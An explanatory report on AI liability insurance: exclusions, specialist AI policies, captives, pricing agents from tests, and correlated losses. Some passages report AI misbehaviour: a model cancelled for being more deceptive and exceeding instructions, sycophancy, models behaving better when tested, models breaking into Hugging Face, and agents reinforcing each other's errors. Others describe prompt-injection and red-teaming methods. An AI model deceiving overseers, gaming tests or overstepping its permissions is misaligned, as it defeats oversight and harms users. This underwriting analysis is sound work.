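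Most of the published numbers concern the first two stages. The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI damage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That figure comes from the Trades Coverage review, but Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes the review differently. It reports that insurers had filed 4,078 state-level records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July, of which 2,369 were already in force, and that the records covered other policies besides general liability, including E&O. An insurer that files one form in 30 states would presumably add 30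 records, so neither figure is the number of insurers. CSIS puts the number of insurers filing in 2026 at more than 60.

A filing "in force" is one that the insurer may now use. Nobody seems to know how many customers' policies contain an exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, had predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use the forms immediately, but in November Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited. The filings leave out much of the market for unusual risks, where insurers do not have to file their wording in the same way, so exclusions may be more common there.

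Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that it would advise clients to buy cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, meanwhile, is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

### One claim under different wordings

Suppose a heating company uses a chatbot, built on a frontier model, to answer customers' questions. The chatbot gives a tenant dangerous instructions for relighting a boiler. The boiler explodes, the tenant is badly burned, and a court orders the company to pay $3 million for the burns and the damage to the building. Each policy in the table has a limit of $5 million.

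| The company's policy | Would the insurer pay? |
|---|---|
| General liability that does not mention AI | Probably, since an accident caused bodily injury and property damage |
| The same policy with CG 40 48 | Probably, because only personal and advertising injury is excluded |
| The same policy with CG 40 47 | No, because the injury arose out of generative AI |
| The same policy, excluding only claims "for" AI errors | Arguable, because the claim is for burns |
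| E&O with Berkley's exclusion | No |
| Standard cyber insurance | Probably not, because nobody breached a computer system |
| A specialist AI policy that covers bodily injury | Yes, if the chatbot meets the policy's conditions |

In a variation on this example, a technician causes the explosion by fitting a valve badly, and the company has used AI only to prepare the estimate for the job. CG 40 47 could still apply if the AI specified the wrong valve, even though a person did nearly all the work. The insurer would have a much weaker case if the AI only added up the prices.

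Suppose instead that the company used no AI, but the boiler's manufacturer had used it to write the manual. Berkley's wording could still exclude an E&O claim because it applies to AI use by "any person or entity". It might even exclude the claim if the tenant's lawyer only alleged that AI was involved. An exclusion from another insurer, Hamilton, would not apply because it is limited to AI use "by the insured".

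Courts have not yet decided a leading case on these exclusions. American judges usually read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, and National Law Review suggests that definitions of AI broad enough that they might include predictive text could count as ambiguous.

### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers sell affirmative coverage, in which the policy lists AI risks and what the insurer will pay for. The main products differ in what triggers a payment.

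| Product | What triggers payment | Limit per customer | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A model performs worse than an agreed standard | Up to $50 million | Companies with a defined AI tool, including those that guarantee it to customers |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, or regulatory violations | Up to $25 million | Businesses that sell or use AI |
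| Testudo | A legal claim over generative AI | $50 million at most | Medium and large businesses that use AI |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failure of an AI agent | Up to $50 million | Companies that build or use agents |
| AXA XL's cyber endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights or breach of the EU AI Act | Part of a cyber policy | Companies that build or run their own generative models |

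Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Suppose a software company guarantees that its tool will misread no more than 2 per cent of mortgage applications, and promises lenders $200 for every error above that. If the tool misreads 3 per cent of 100,000 applications, the company owes its customers $200,000. Munich Re could cover that cost, and can test the tool before it sets a price. A single terrible answer would not trigger payment if the tool still met its target overall, so aiSure is a poor fit for the boiler explosion.

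Testudo began selling cover in January 2026. Its claims-made policy covers bodily injury, property damage, financial loss, defamation, intellectual property infringement and data leaks, so the heating company could have used it to replace the cover that CG 40 47 removed. Lewin-Smith told Ross (2026) that Testudo can quote a price within an hour, based on the underlying model, how the customer uses it and the customer's business. But at launch Testudo planned to turn away both developers and companies that customise a foundation model to build a product, on the grounds that technology E&O already covers them.

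The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its insurance to an audit against its own safety standard. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. AXA XL's endorsement does not cover businesses that only use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT, so it leaves out most businesses that use AI.

Other insurers have added narrower products. In December 2025, Coalition launched cover for the cost of responding to deepfakes, and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB introduced a policy for small businesses in March 2026. The Lloyd's insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June.

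Affirmative policies also have gaps. Some cover only a model the customer has listed, and only for the listed purpose, so a company might lose its cover by switching to a newer model. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could include any large language model. Some exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 products, policies and exclusions to measure how much the market covers. They found a public position for 461 combinations. Insurers appeared to cover the threat in 53 per cent of these, excluded it in 20 per cent and left it unclear in the rest. The researchers relied largely on marketing material and treat the 53 per cent as an upper bound, because the contracts may cover less. By their coding, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company covers 44 threats and aiSure covers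 12, but an insurer that covers more threats will not necessarily pay more claims.

In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90 per cent saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. A limit of $25 million would be ample for the heating company but would make little difference to a frontier developer.

### What the developers have

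The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was significantly lower, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025). No later figure appears to be public. Even $300 million would have fallen $100 million short of the $400 million judgment in the earlier example. OpenAI's general liability and E&O policies might also pay for AI losses if they do not exclude them.

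Developers would buy more cover if they could. Lewin-Smith says that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that nobody sells that much. Lewin-Smith has an interest in describing a shortage, but Aon, which arranges OpenAI's insurance, also says that the industry doesn't have enough capacity for model providers. Insurers worry most that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

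The cover is also small compared with OpenAI's own money. If OpenAI ends 2026 with about $88 billion, $300 million would be roughly a third of 1 per cent of it. One reason to buy the cover anyway is to reassure investors and regulators, because a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to cover some of it.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated to train its models, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The total is five times OpenAI's reported cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic was using its own money towards the settlement. CSIS describes the whole sum as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, but EconoFact says it is unclear how much Anthropic will pay directly. The settlement therefore does not show whether Anthropic had insurance for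 the claim.

Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1, the prospectus it filed before going public, that its insurance may not be enough. The risks it lists include misuse by third parties, the models' own behaviour and use in high-risk settings. National Law Review quotes Anthropic as describing the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" and reports its warning that some cover may be unavailable on reasonable terms or at all. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so this warning is not an estimate of what insurers could pay. It does make it harder for investors to say later that they expected insurance to cover a disaster.

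### Captives and self-insurance

OpenAI has considered self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money to pay claims. It has also discussed a captive, an insurance company that it would own. OpenAI's job advert *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* lists leading the evaluation of captive insurance as a duty. CSIS says that Anthropic has reportedly explored a captive too, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks. The use of captives to insure the physical risks of AI data centres is also spreading, according to Naik (2026) in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*.

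A captive, which CSIS calls "a balance sheet partition", does not by itself move a loss to anyone else. Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive, which sells it a $500 million liability policy. If a court then orders the developer to pay $400 million, the captive pays, but the developer's group still loses $400 million, as it would have without the captive.

The group bears the whole loss unless the captive buys reinsurance. If a reinsurer had agreed to pay losses above $100 million, it would pay $300 million of that judgment and the captive would pay the rest. Reinsurers generally deal only with insurers, so a captive gives the developer direct access to them, though it does not make them more willing to cover frontier AI.

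A captive can also cover risks that outside insurers exclude, and it can bring tax advantages. It builds a record of claims that might later persuade an outside insurer to offer a policy. Self-insurance without a captive is simpler, but the developer can spend the money it sets aside on something else, and all its creditors can claim a share of that money if it goes bankrupt.

The separation could help victims a little in a bankruptcy. In the earlier example, victims received $144 billion of a bankrupt developer's $240 billion. If $20 billion of that money had been in a captive that paid only victims, they would have received that $20 billion plus $128 billion from the bankruptcy, for a total of $148 billion. The developer's suppliers would have received $4 billion less. This works only if the captive still has the money, and captives often lend funds back to their parents. A loan to a bankrupt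 developer would be worth much less than cash. If the policy only reimburses the developer for damages it has already paid, victims might get nothing from the captive once the developer can't pay.

A developer's captive also doesn't insure the developer's customers. The heating company would still need its own insurance. If its insurer had added CG 40 47 to the policy, the burned tenant might collect very little from the company and sue the developer for the rest.

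## How an insurer can price the risks of a deployed model

Suppose the heating company's insurer adds CG 40 47, the generative AI exclusion, to its general liability policy, and the company applies for a specialist AI policy to fill the gap. Its chatbot is now a customer-service agent that can also book technicians and issue refunds. The underwriter must estimate how often the agent will cause a claim and how much those claims will cost, but the agent is only six months old and has not yet led to any claims.

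### Why past claims are a poor guide

Insurers usually set prices from past losses. A motor insurer can rely on past crash rates for drivers of a certain age because next year's drivers will probably crash at much the same rate. AI agents change too quickly for this. Trout and colleagues cite research showing that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Data on claims also arrives slowly, so an insurer pricing a policy for 2027 might have to rely on lawsuits settled in 2026 over models from 2024.

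An insurer that relies on old data can overestimate how often incidents happen and underestimate how much they cost. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) built an index of public incident reports and another of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, but usage grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80 per cent over the whole period. An insurer that still used the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as occurred. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more expensive, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Trout and colleagues warn that the figures are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Public databases also rarely record what an incident cost.

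Insurers are reluctant to work without a claims history. Flo and Rudolf, two entrepreneurs who spent a month planning an AI insurance company when Claude 3.5 was a leading model, gave up after finding no reinsurer willing to work with them. They had intended to use the claims history of human professionals. If reviewers found that an AI lawyer made mistakes as often as human lawyers did, the insurer would assume the same rate of malpractice claims for both. The heating company's underwriter could compare the agent with call-centre staff in the same way. But an employee usually makes one mistake at a time, while a flawed agent may give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers.

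Insurers have priced a new technology with little loss data before. Early nuclear insurers in the United States put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, and a later study found that this was roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated 1 in 20,000. Trout and colleagues give much of the credit to the insurers' engineers, who inspected the plants. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, so an inspection remains useful for longer than a test of an AI agent.

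### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues propose that test results and usage data should stand in for the missing claims. Their calculation starts with the amount of use, the probability of a loss and its cost. It helps to split the probability in two, because a test can measure only the first part:

Expected loss = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that cause a claim × cost per claim

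Suppose the agent will handle 1 million conversations a year. In tests, it gives a seriously wrong answer or takes a wrong action in 1 per cent of them. Customers ignore or correct most of these failures, but 1 failure in 1,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. The insurer therefore expects ten claims a year, costing $200,000 in total.

The premium must cover more than that. The insurer spends $60,000 on testing, administration and the broker's commission. It adds a quarter of the expected loss, or $50,000, in case its estimates are too low. It also holds $400,000 of capital against a bad year, and its investors want a 10 per cent return on that money, which costs another $40,000. (A charge for losses that hit many customers at once would come on top.)

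Now suppose the company adds a filter that checks the agent's answers against the boiler manuals, and the failure rate halves.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of failures that cause a claim | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Claims a year | 10 | 5 |
| Cost per claim | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Expected loss** | **$200,000** | **$100,000** |
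| Expenses | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of capital | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Premium** | **$350,000** | **$225,000** |

The premium falls by $125,000, so a filter that costs $80,000 a year pays for itself. The capital charge stays the same because the filter may not reduce the worst possible loss. A discount of 36 per cent would be large but has precedent. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer up to 25 per cent off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent after engineering inspections.

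The discount makes sense only if the filter prevents the failures that lead to claims. If it mainly corrects mistakes about opening hours, the failure rate could halve while the number of claims stayed at ten. The share of failures that lead to a claim would have doubled, and the insurer would have given away $125,000. An underwriter should therefore count dangerous and trivial failures separately.

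The premium formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* multiplies the expected loss by factors for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once, then divides by one minus the profit margin. An agent that gives financial advice would cost more to insure than a similar one that manages a shop's stock. The formula has no separate terms for expenses or capital, so an insurer would have to recover those costs through the other terms.

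An insurer can learn little from tests about the last two numbers in the expected-loss calculation. Flo and Rudolf point out that the size of a loss depends almost entirely on its context, and the chance of a claim depends partly on whether the customer decides to sue. Trout and colleagues would estimate costs from similar claims that did not involve AI. If 1 failure in 500 leads to a claim instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $400,000, which is more than the premium.

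The amount of use is easier to measure, but it can change quickly when a company moves from a trial to full service. If the agent handled 2 million conversations instead of 1 million, the expected loss would again be $400,000. The insurer could charge by the conversation, much as some motor insurers charge by the mile. Trout and colleagues suggest getting the data from cloud companies and model developers, which can see how often a customer calls a model, which version it uses, which tools its agent uses and whether it has turned off the content filters. In a dispute over a loss, however, the developer might be supplying evidence about a failure it could be liable for.

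### What the underwriter inspects

Insurers traditionally use annual questionnaires to learn about applicants, but companies often misunderstand the questions or give false answers. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to test the AI system as well.

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, lets an underwriter compare models but reveals little about how the heating company uses one. A performance test is more useful because it gives the finished agent the kind of work it will do. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched a service that tests finished applications in this way, including the effects of a company's own data, instructions and safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Differences in safeguards apparently explain why results varied widely when researchers tried to extract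 copyrighted books from comparable models by different developers.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make the agent misbehave, which helps the underwriter judge how bad a failure could be. They might ask for another customer's address, or send the agent an email with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. They should also try long conversations, since an agent that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth attempt. If several agents work together, testers can feed false data to one of them and see whether the others detect it.

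**Permissions.** Some of the cheapest safeguards limit what an agent can do. Under the "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from outsiders, seeing private data, and contacting outsiders or making important changes. The heating company's agent has all three, because it reads customers' emails, sees their addresses and issues refunds. A hidden instruction in an email could therefore make it leak data or pay a fraudster. The company could fix this by requiring an employee to approve refunds and outgoing messages. An underwriter who checked permissions at PocketOS would have had good reason to object to the powerful credential its coding agent found.

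**Human approval.** An employee who approves 500 refunds an hour is probably not reading them. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often employees overrule the agent. An underwriter should also ask who is responsible for the agent, what that person knows about AI and whether they have the power to switch it off.

The company needs logs of what customers asked, what the agent answered and which tools it used. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that calls for tamper-proof logs, a separate identity for each agent, permissions limited to the task and a way to stop an agent immediately. An underwriter could use the guidance as a checklist.

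### Standards, and who pays the auditor

Inspecting every customer this thoroughly would cost too much, so insurers would like to rely on certificates. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks.

| Standard | Who sets it | Can a company get a certificate? | Sets pass marks for tests? | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Yes | Yes | Every quarter |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | No | Not known |
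| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Yes | No | Probably every five years |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST (US government) | No | No | Every few years |

AIUC-1, NIST's framework, STAR for AI and ISO 42001 differ most in how specific they are. For invented answers, AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against source documents. It also requires the agent to pass tests run by an outside organisation. NIST's framework recommends safeguards but requires nothing, while STAR for AI has a general requirement to check outputs. ISO 42001 does not mention invented answers and requires a company only to define and document its own checks. AIUC-1 gives an underwriter the most information about an agent, but it is more burdensome than the others and changes more often. In court, NIST's framework may carry more weight than ISO 42001, because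 American judges have tended to prefer free guidance from a government body.

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard and employs three of the report's authors, who disclose this and judge all four standards by the same criteria. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC co-founders Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers can be trusted to reward good safeguards because their profits depend on judging risk accurately. This argument is strongest for a company that pays the claims itself, because one that earns its money by selling policies or certificates loses less when a certified agent fails.

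The company that wants a certificate usually pays the auditor, and an auditor that fails too many customers may lose business. Trout and colleagues report that more than 500 firms in Britain sell AI assurance services and few if any have accreditation from the national accreditation body. An insurer could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself, or by refusing certificates from auditors whose customers make too many claims.

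California has passed two laws on the problem. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that from 2029, auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law must register, keep their reports for ten years and turn down work in which they have a conflict of interest. Auditors can also apply for a higher, voluntary level of state approval. The governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that the industry cannot be expected to "grade its own homework". But neither law requires companies to have an audit, and a private audit against AIUC-1 alone would probably fall outside the registration rule.

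### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set standards themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would examine frontier models before release (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). FINRA is the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

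Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as first reported in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA, by contrast, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. The companies have not said how the new body would enforce its rules.

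Such a body could give the heating company's insurer evidence about the agent's underlying model, which a small customer cannot examine. The insurer would still have to test the agent. It would also want to know whether the body had ever delayed or rejected a model from one of its founders.

### What the policy should say

The underwriter has priced one agent for one purpose, so the policy should describe both. The policy might cover an agent that answers questions about heating, books visits and issues refunds of up to $200. If the company later used the agent to arrange loans, the insurer could refuse a claim over a bad loan.

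The policy also has to deal with changes to the model. A sensible compromise would be to cover a new version for a short time, perhaps 30 days, while the company repeats the performance tests. Covering only the model named in the application would be too strict, because developers retire old models and the company may have no choice about switching. But covering every later version automatically would be risky. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, then withdrew the update a week later because it had made the model too eager to please users, even reinforcing some users' delusions. thezvi reported that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

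Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model for now, because one flaw could affect thousands of policies. If the model's own errors account for 60 per cent of the heating company's expected loss, the exclusion cuts the insured part of that loss from $200,000 to $80,000. The premium should fall too, but the company would be uninsured for its most likely claims. It could try to recover those losses from the developer, up to any cap in their contract.

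Another clause determines whether several losses count as one claim. Suppose the agent gives 40 customers the same wrong information about a warranty and each loses $5,000. If the company has a deductible of $10,000 per claim, the insurer pays nothing if these are 40 separate claims, but $190,000 if they are one claim for $200,000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state which losses to group together, such as those from the same faulty dataset.

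### Investigating a claim

Eight months into the policy, the agent tells a tenant how to relight a boiler and the boiler explodes. Someone must first switch the agent off or restore an earlier version so that it doesn't repeat the advice to other customers. Cyber insurers already keep specialists on call for this kind of emergency, and Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to do the same.

The insurer's claims adjuster then has to find out where the advice came from. The underlying model may have invented it. The company may have stored an outdated manual in the database that the agent searches, or told the agent to avoid sending out technicians. The agent may also have read a misleading web page that has since disappeared. Under a policy that excludes failures in the underlying model, the insurer owes nothing if the model invented the advice and up to $3 million if the advice came from the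 company's manual or instructions.

To find out whether dangerous advice came from the model or from what the company added, an adjuster can ask the underlying model the same question without the company's instructions, data or software. Because a model's answers vary, the adjuster has to ask many times. If the bare model gives the dangerous advice in 3 of 1,000 attempts and the full agent gives it in 240, the company's additions probably caused the difference. If both give it in 3 attempts, the model is the likelier cause. The adjuster should also read the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved and any data the company used to train it further. Examining the model's internal workings might settle a difficult case, but the methods are immature and developers would be reluctant to give outsiders that much access.

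All of this requires good logs and access to the model version that gave the advice. American insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so poor records would tend to help the heating company. The insurer may therefore make record-keeping a condition of cover, although few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation.

A thorough investigation could also help the tenant's lawyers prove negligence. Trout and colleagues say that some companies hit by cyberattacks have suppressed their investigators' findings for this reason. If AI companies do the same, the insurer may pay the claim without learning how to price the next policy.

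### How the method could fail

Tests are poor at measuring rare disasters. Suppose 1 conversation in 50 million ends in an explosion that costs $3 million. With 1 million conversations a year, this adds $60,000 to the expected annual loss, but a test of 10,000 conversations would have a 1-in-5,000 chance of including one. Even if the agent gave no dangerous answers in that test, the underwriter could not rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of up to about 300 a year. Red teaming is better at finding dangerous answers because testers look for them deliberately, but it does not show how often ordinary customers will receive them.

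Many real failures also go unnoticed, because a faulty agent may keep giving plausible but wrong answers where a broken website would usually show an error message. If the test questions resemble only the problems the company already knows about, both the test and the logs will make the agent look safer than it is.

A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines for judging whether it is safe to train a new model include checking for this, according to thezvi. If the agent failed in 1 per cent of tests but 3 per cent of real conversations, the expected loss would be $600,000 instead of $200,000. Such a gap is probably a bigger concern for deception or unauthorised actions than for honest mistakes about boiler parts. An underwriter can check for one by grading a random sample of real conversations, if customers' privacy allows.

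The applicant always knows more than the insurer. The heating company could test ten versions of its agent and submit only the best result, or relax a safeguard once it had the policy. This could lead to adverse selection and moral hazard. The insurer can respond by choosing the tester, repeating tests without warning and charging less to companies that allow deeper access. Surveys suggest that many underwriters are too trusting. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

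### When the applicant is a frontier developer

An insurer could cover thousands of companies like the heating company and correct its prices as claims came in, but there are only a few frontier developers. If an insurer covered six of them for ten years, it would have 60 years of combined experience, which is too little to estimate how likely a disaster is when each developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one in a year.

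Customer use is also a poor measure of a developer's risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage them. An underwriter would therefore have to inspect how a developer contains and monitors its unreleased models, as well as the safeguards on those it sells.

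AIUC-1 would be little help, because it has no controls for companies that supply the underlying model. A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, might be a better source. OpenAI wants to prepare something like this, with approval from senior leaders, before it trains its most capable models, but it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Thezvi doubts that even the complete process would be enough for sufficiently advanced AI.

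Other evidence will come from incident reports under California's SB 53 and from the Illinois audits, which will be annual and begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*). An underwriter could compare these records with what the developer said in its application. But the developer will know far more about its models than any outsider. Flo and Rudolf concluded that frontier developers were poor customers for this reason, and because such large companies mostly did not need outside insurance. Developers have since sought more cover than insurers will sell, but the information gap remains.

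The exclusion for failures in the underlying model also makes no sense for a developer, since it would remove most of what the developer wants to insure. Without it, the insurer has to price the model's worst failures. For a $10 billion loss, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 implies an expected annual loss of $10 million, while 1 in 10,000 implies $1 million. No current test could show which estimate was closer.

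## Why correlated and catastrophic losses are hard to insure

An insurer can misjudge individual customers and still make a profit, as long as it covers many of them and their losses have separate causes. But businesses that use AI often rely on the same few models, so one fault could harm thousands of them in the same week. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause will produce claims on many policies at once.

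### Why pooling fails when losses share a cause

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average, whether or not the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how much payouts vary from year to year) is about $3 million, so the insurer will rarely pay more than $20 million. If the losses all occur together, it has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 billion.

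Most real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes. If every policy has the same risk and every pair of policies is equally correlated, then:

Variance of the average loss = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Here σ² is the variance of the loss on one policy, n is the number of policies, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two policies, which is 0 if losses are independent and 1 if they always occur together. When ρ is 0, the variance of the average loss per policy shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds policies. When ρ is above 0, that variance never falls below ρ × σ², however many policies the insurer sells.

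This table gives the standard deviation of the insurer's total losses as a percentage of its expected losses.

| Correlation | 1,000 policies | 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 104% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 316% | 315% |
| 1 | 995% | 995% |

Selling ten times as many policies makes an insurer's results much steadier if losses are independent, but makes almost no difference if they have a correlation of even 0.01. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a failure that hits every customer is enough to produce that correlation. An insurer with ten years of claims data would almost certainly have seen no sign of this risk.

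### What AI users have in common

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of the computing that AI agents run on. A faulty update or the loss of a model could therefore affect thousands of policyholders at once. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 model three days after releasing it, under pressure from the US government (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, *AI Catastrophe Risk*). The model returned on 1 July. Few businesses can have come to depend on it in three days, but the withdrawal of an older model would have been much more disruptive.

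Many companies that build AI products keep a second provider as a backup. That works well in an outage, because everyone can see that the model is down, but less well if the model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

Some weaknesses affect every provider's models. Researchers have demonstrated hidden instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another, and have found flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Nobody has yet caused a major loss this way. Trout and colleagues point out that AI companies replace much of their software every few months, which gives old flaws less time to do damage.

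Losses could also spread as agents react to one another, even if no single agent is faulty. Stock-trading programs have caused sudden crashes because each sold when the others did, and purchasing or payment agents might do something similar. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time.

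A court ruling can create many claims without any new accident. If an appeal court held that chatbots are products, people injured in earlier years could bring suits that insurers had assumed would fail. Insurers that had sold occurrence policies in those years would have to pay. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Insurers can't protect themselves against this by spreading their customers across several model providers.

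Some in the industry doubt that accumulation is a serious problem yet. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reported in 2025 that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and two modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence, did not consider AI a single point of failure, because too few companies depended on it for enough of their revenue. Business spending on frontier AI more than tripled that year, and CyberCube has since changed its view. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, who work there, now say that thousands of organisations depend on a handful of models.

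Low AI claims so far are weak evidence that the risk is small, since a portfolio exposed to a rare shared failure looks healthy until the failure happens. The insurer Allianz says that AI is not among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses, and that the cases it is tracking could cost the industry about $100 million, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk and are only the tip of the iceberg* (2026). PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures think warnings about AI risk are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. The brokers Aon and Gallagher Re, which have both warned of systemic risk from AI failures (Visavadia, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, 2026; Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*), do earn commission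 from arranging reinsurance.

### How insurers build a catastrophe scenario

Insurers have no past claims from a disaster that has not happened, so they imagine one in detail and estimate what they would owe. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 businesses that use AI agents. One model provider releases a faulty update, and for three days agents approve refunds that they should refuse. If 30 per cent of the businesses use that provider, 6,000 have the faulty model. If 40 per cent of those let their agents pay refunds, 2,400 lose money. At an average of $100,000 each after deductibles, the insurer owes $240 million.

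A modelling firm repeats this for thousands of variations, such as longer failures or different providers, and gives each a yearly probability. It then simulates many years and ranks them by cost. In 10,000 simulated years, the loss in the 50th most expensive is the "1-in-200-year" loss, which an insurer can use to decide how much reinsurance to buy. When a real event occurs, modellers can match it to similar events in their catalogue. After an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025, Moody's selected the most similar simulated events so that insurers could run them against their own policies, according to Lister, Lawrence and Ali in *Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST*.

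The percentages are the least reliable inputs to an estimate of AI losses. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, for example, but can't easily show what it uses Claude for. If 80 per cent of the affected businesses let their agents pay refunds, rather than 40 per cent, the loss doubles.

Several organisations have published AI scenarios, but few include loss figures. CyberCube's framework sorts AI disasters into six categories, from copyright disputes to supply chain failures, without estimating what any of them would cost. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, lists dozens of possible AI losses by type of policy, including a chatbot that contributes to a suicide and a navigation system that runs a ship aground. It gives no amounts either, and it has removed the two scenarios in which losses accumulate across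 many policies.

Lloyd's has modelled other risks in more detail. According to TRT World's *Extreme weather events may cost global economy up to $5T*, Lloyd's modelled three severities of a scenario in which extreme weather disrupts food and water supplies, with global losses from $3 trillion to $17.6 trillion over five years. The weighted average was $5 trillion, and the expected loss was $711 billion after allowing for the chance that the disaster would not happen.

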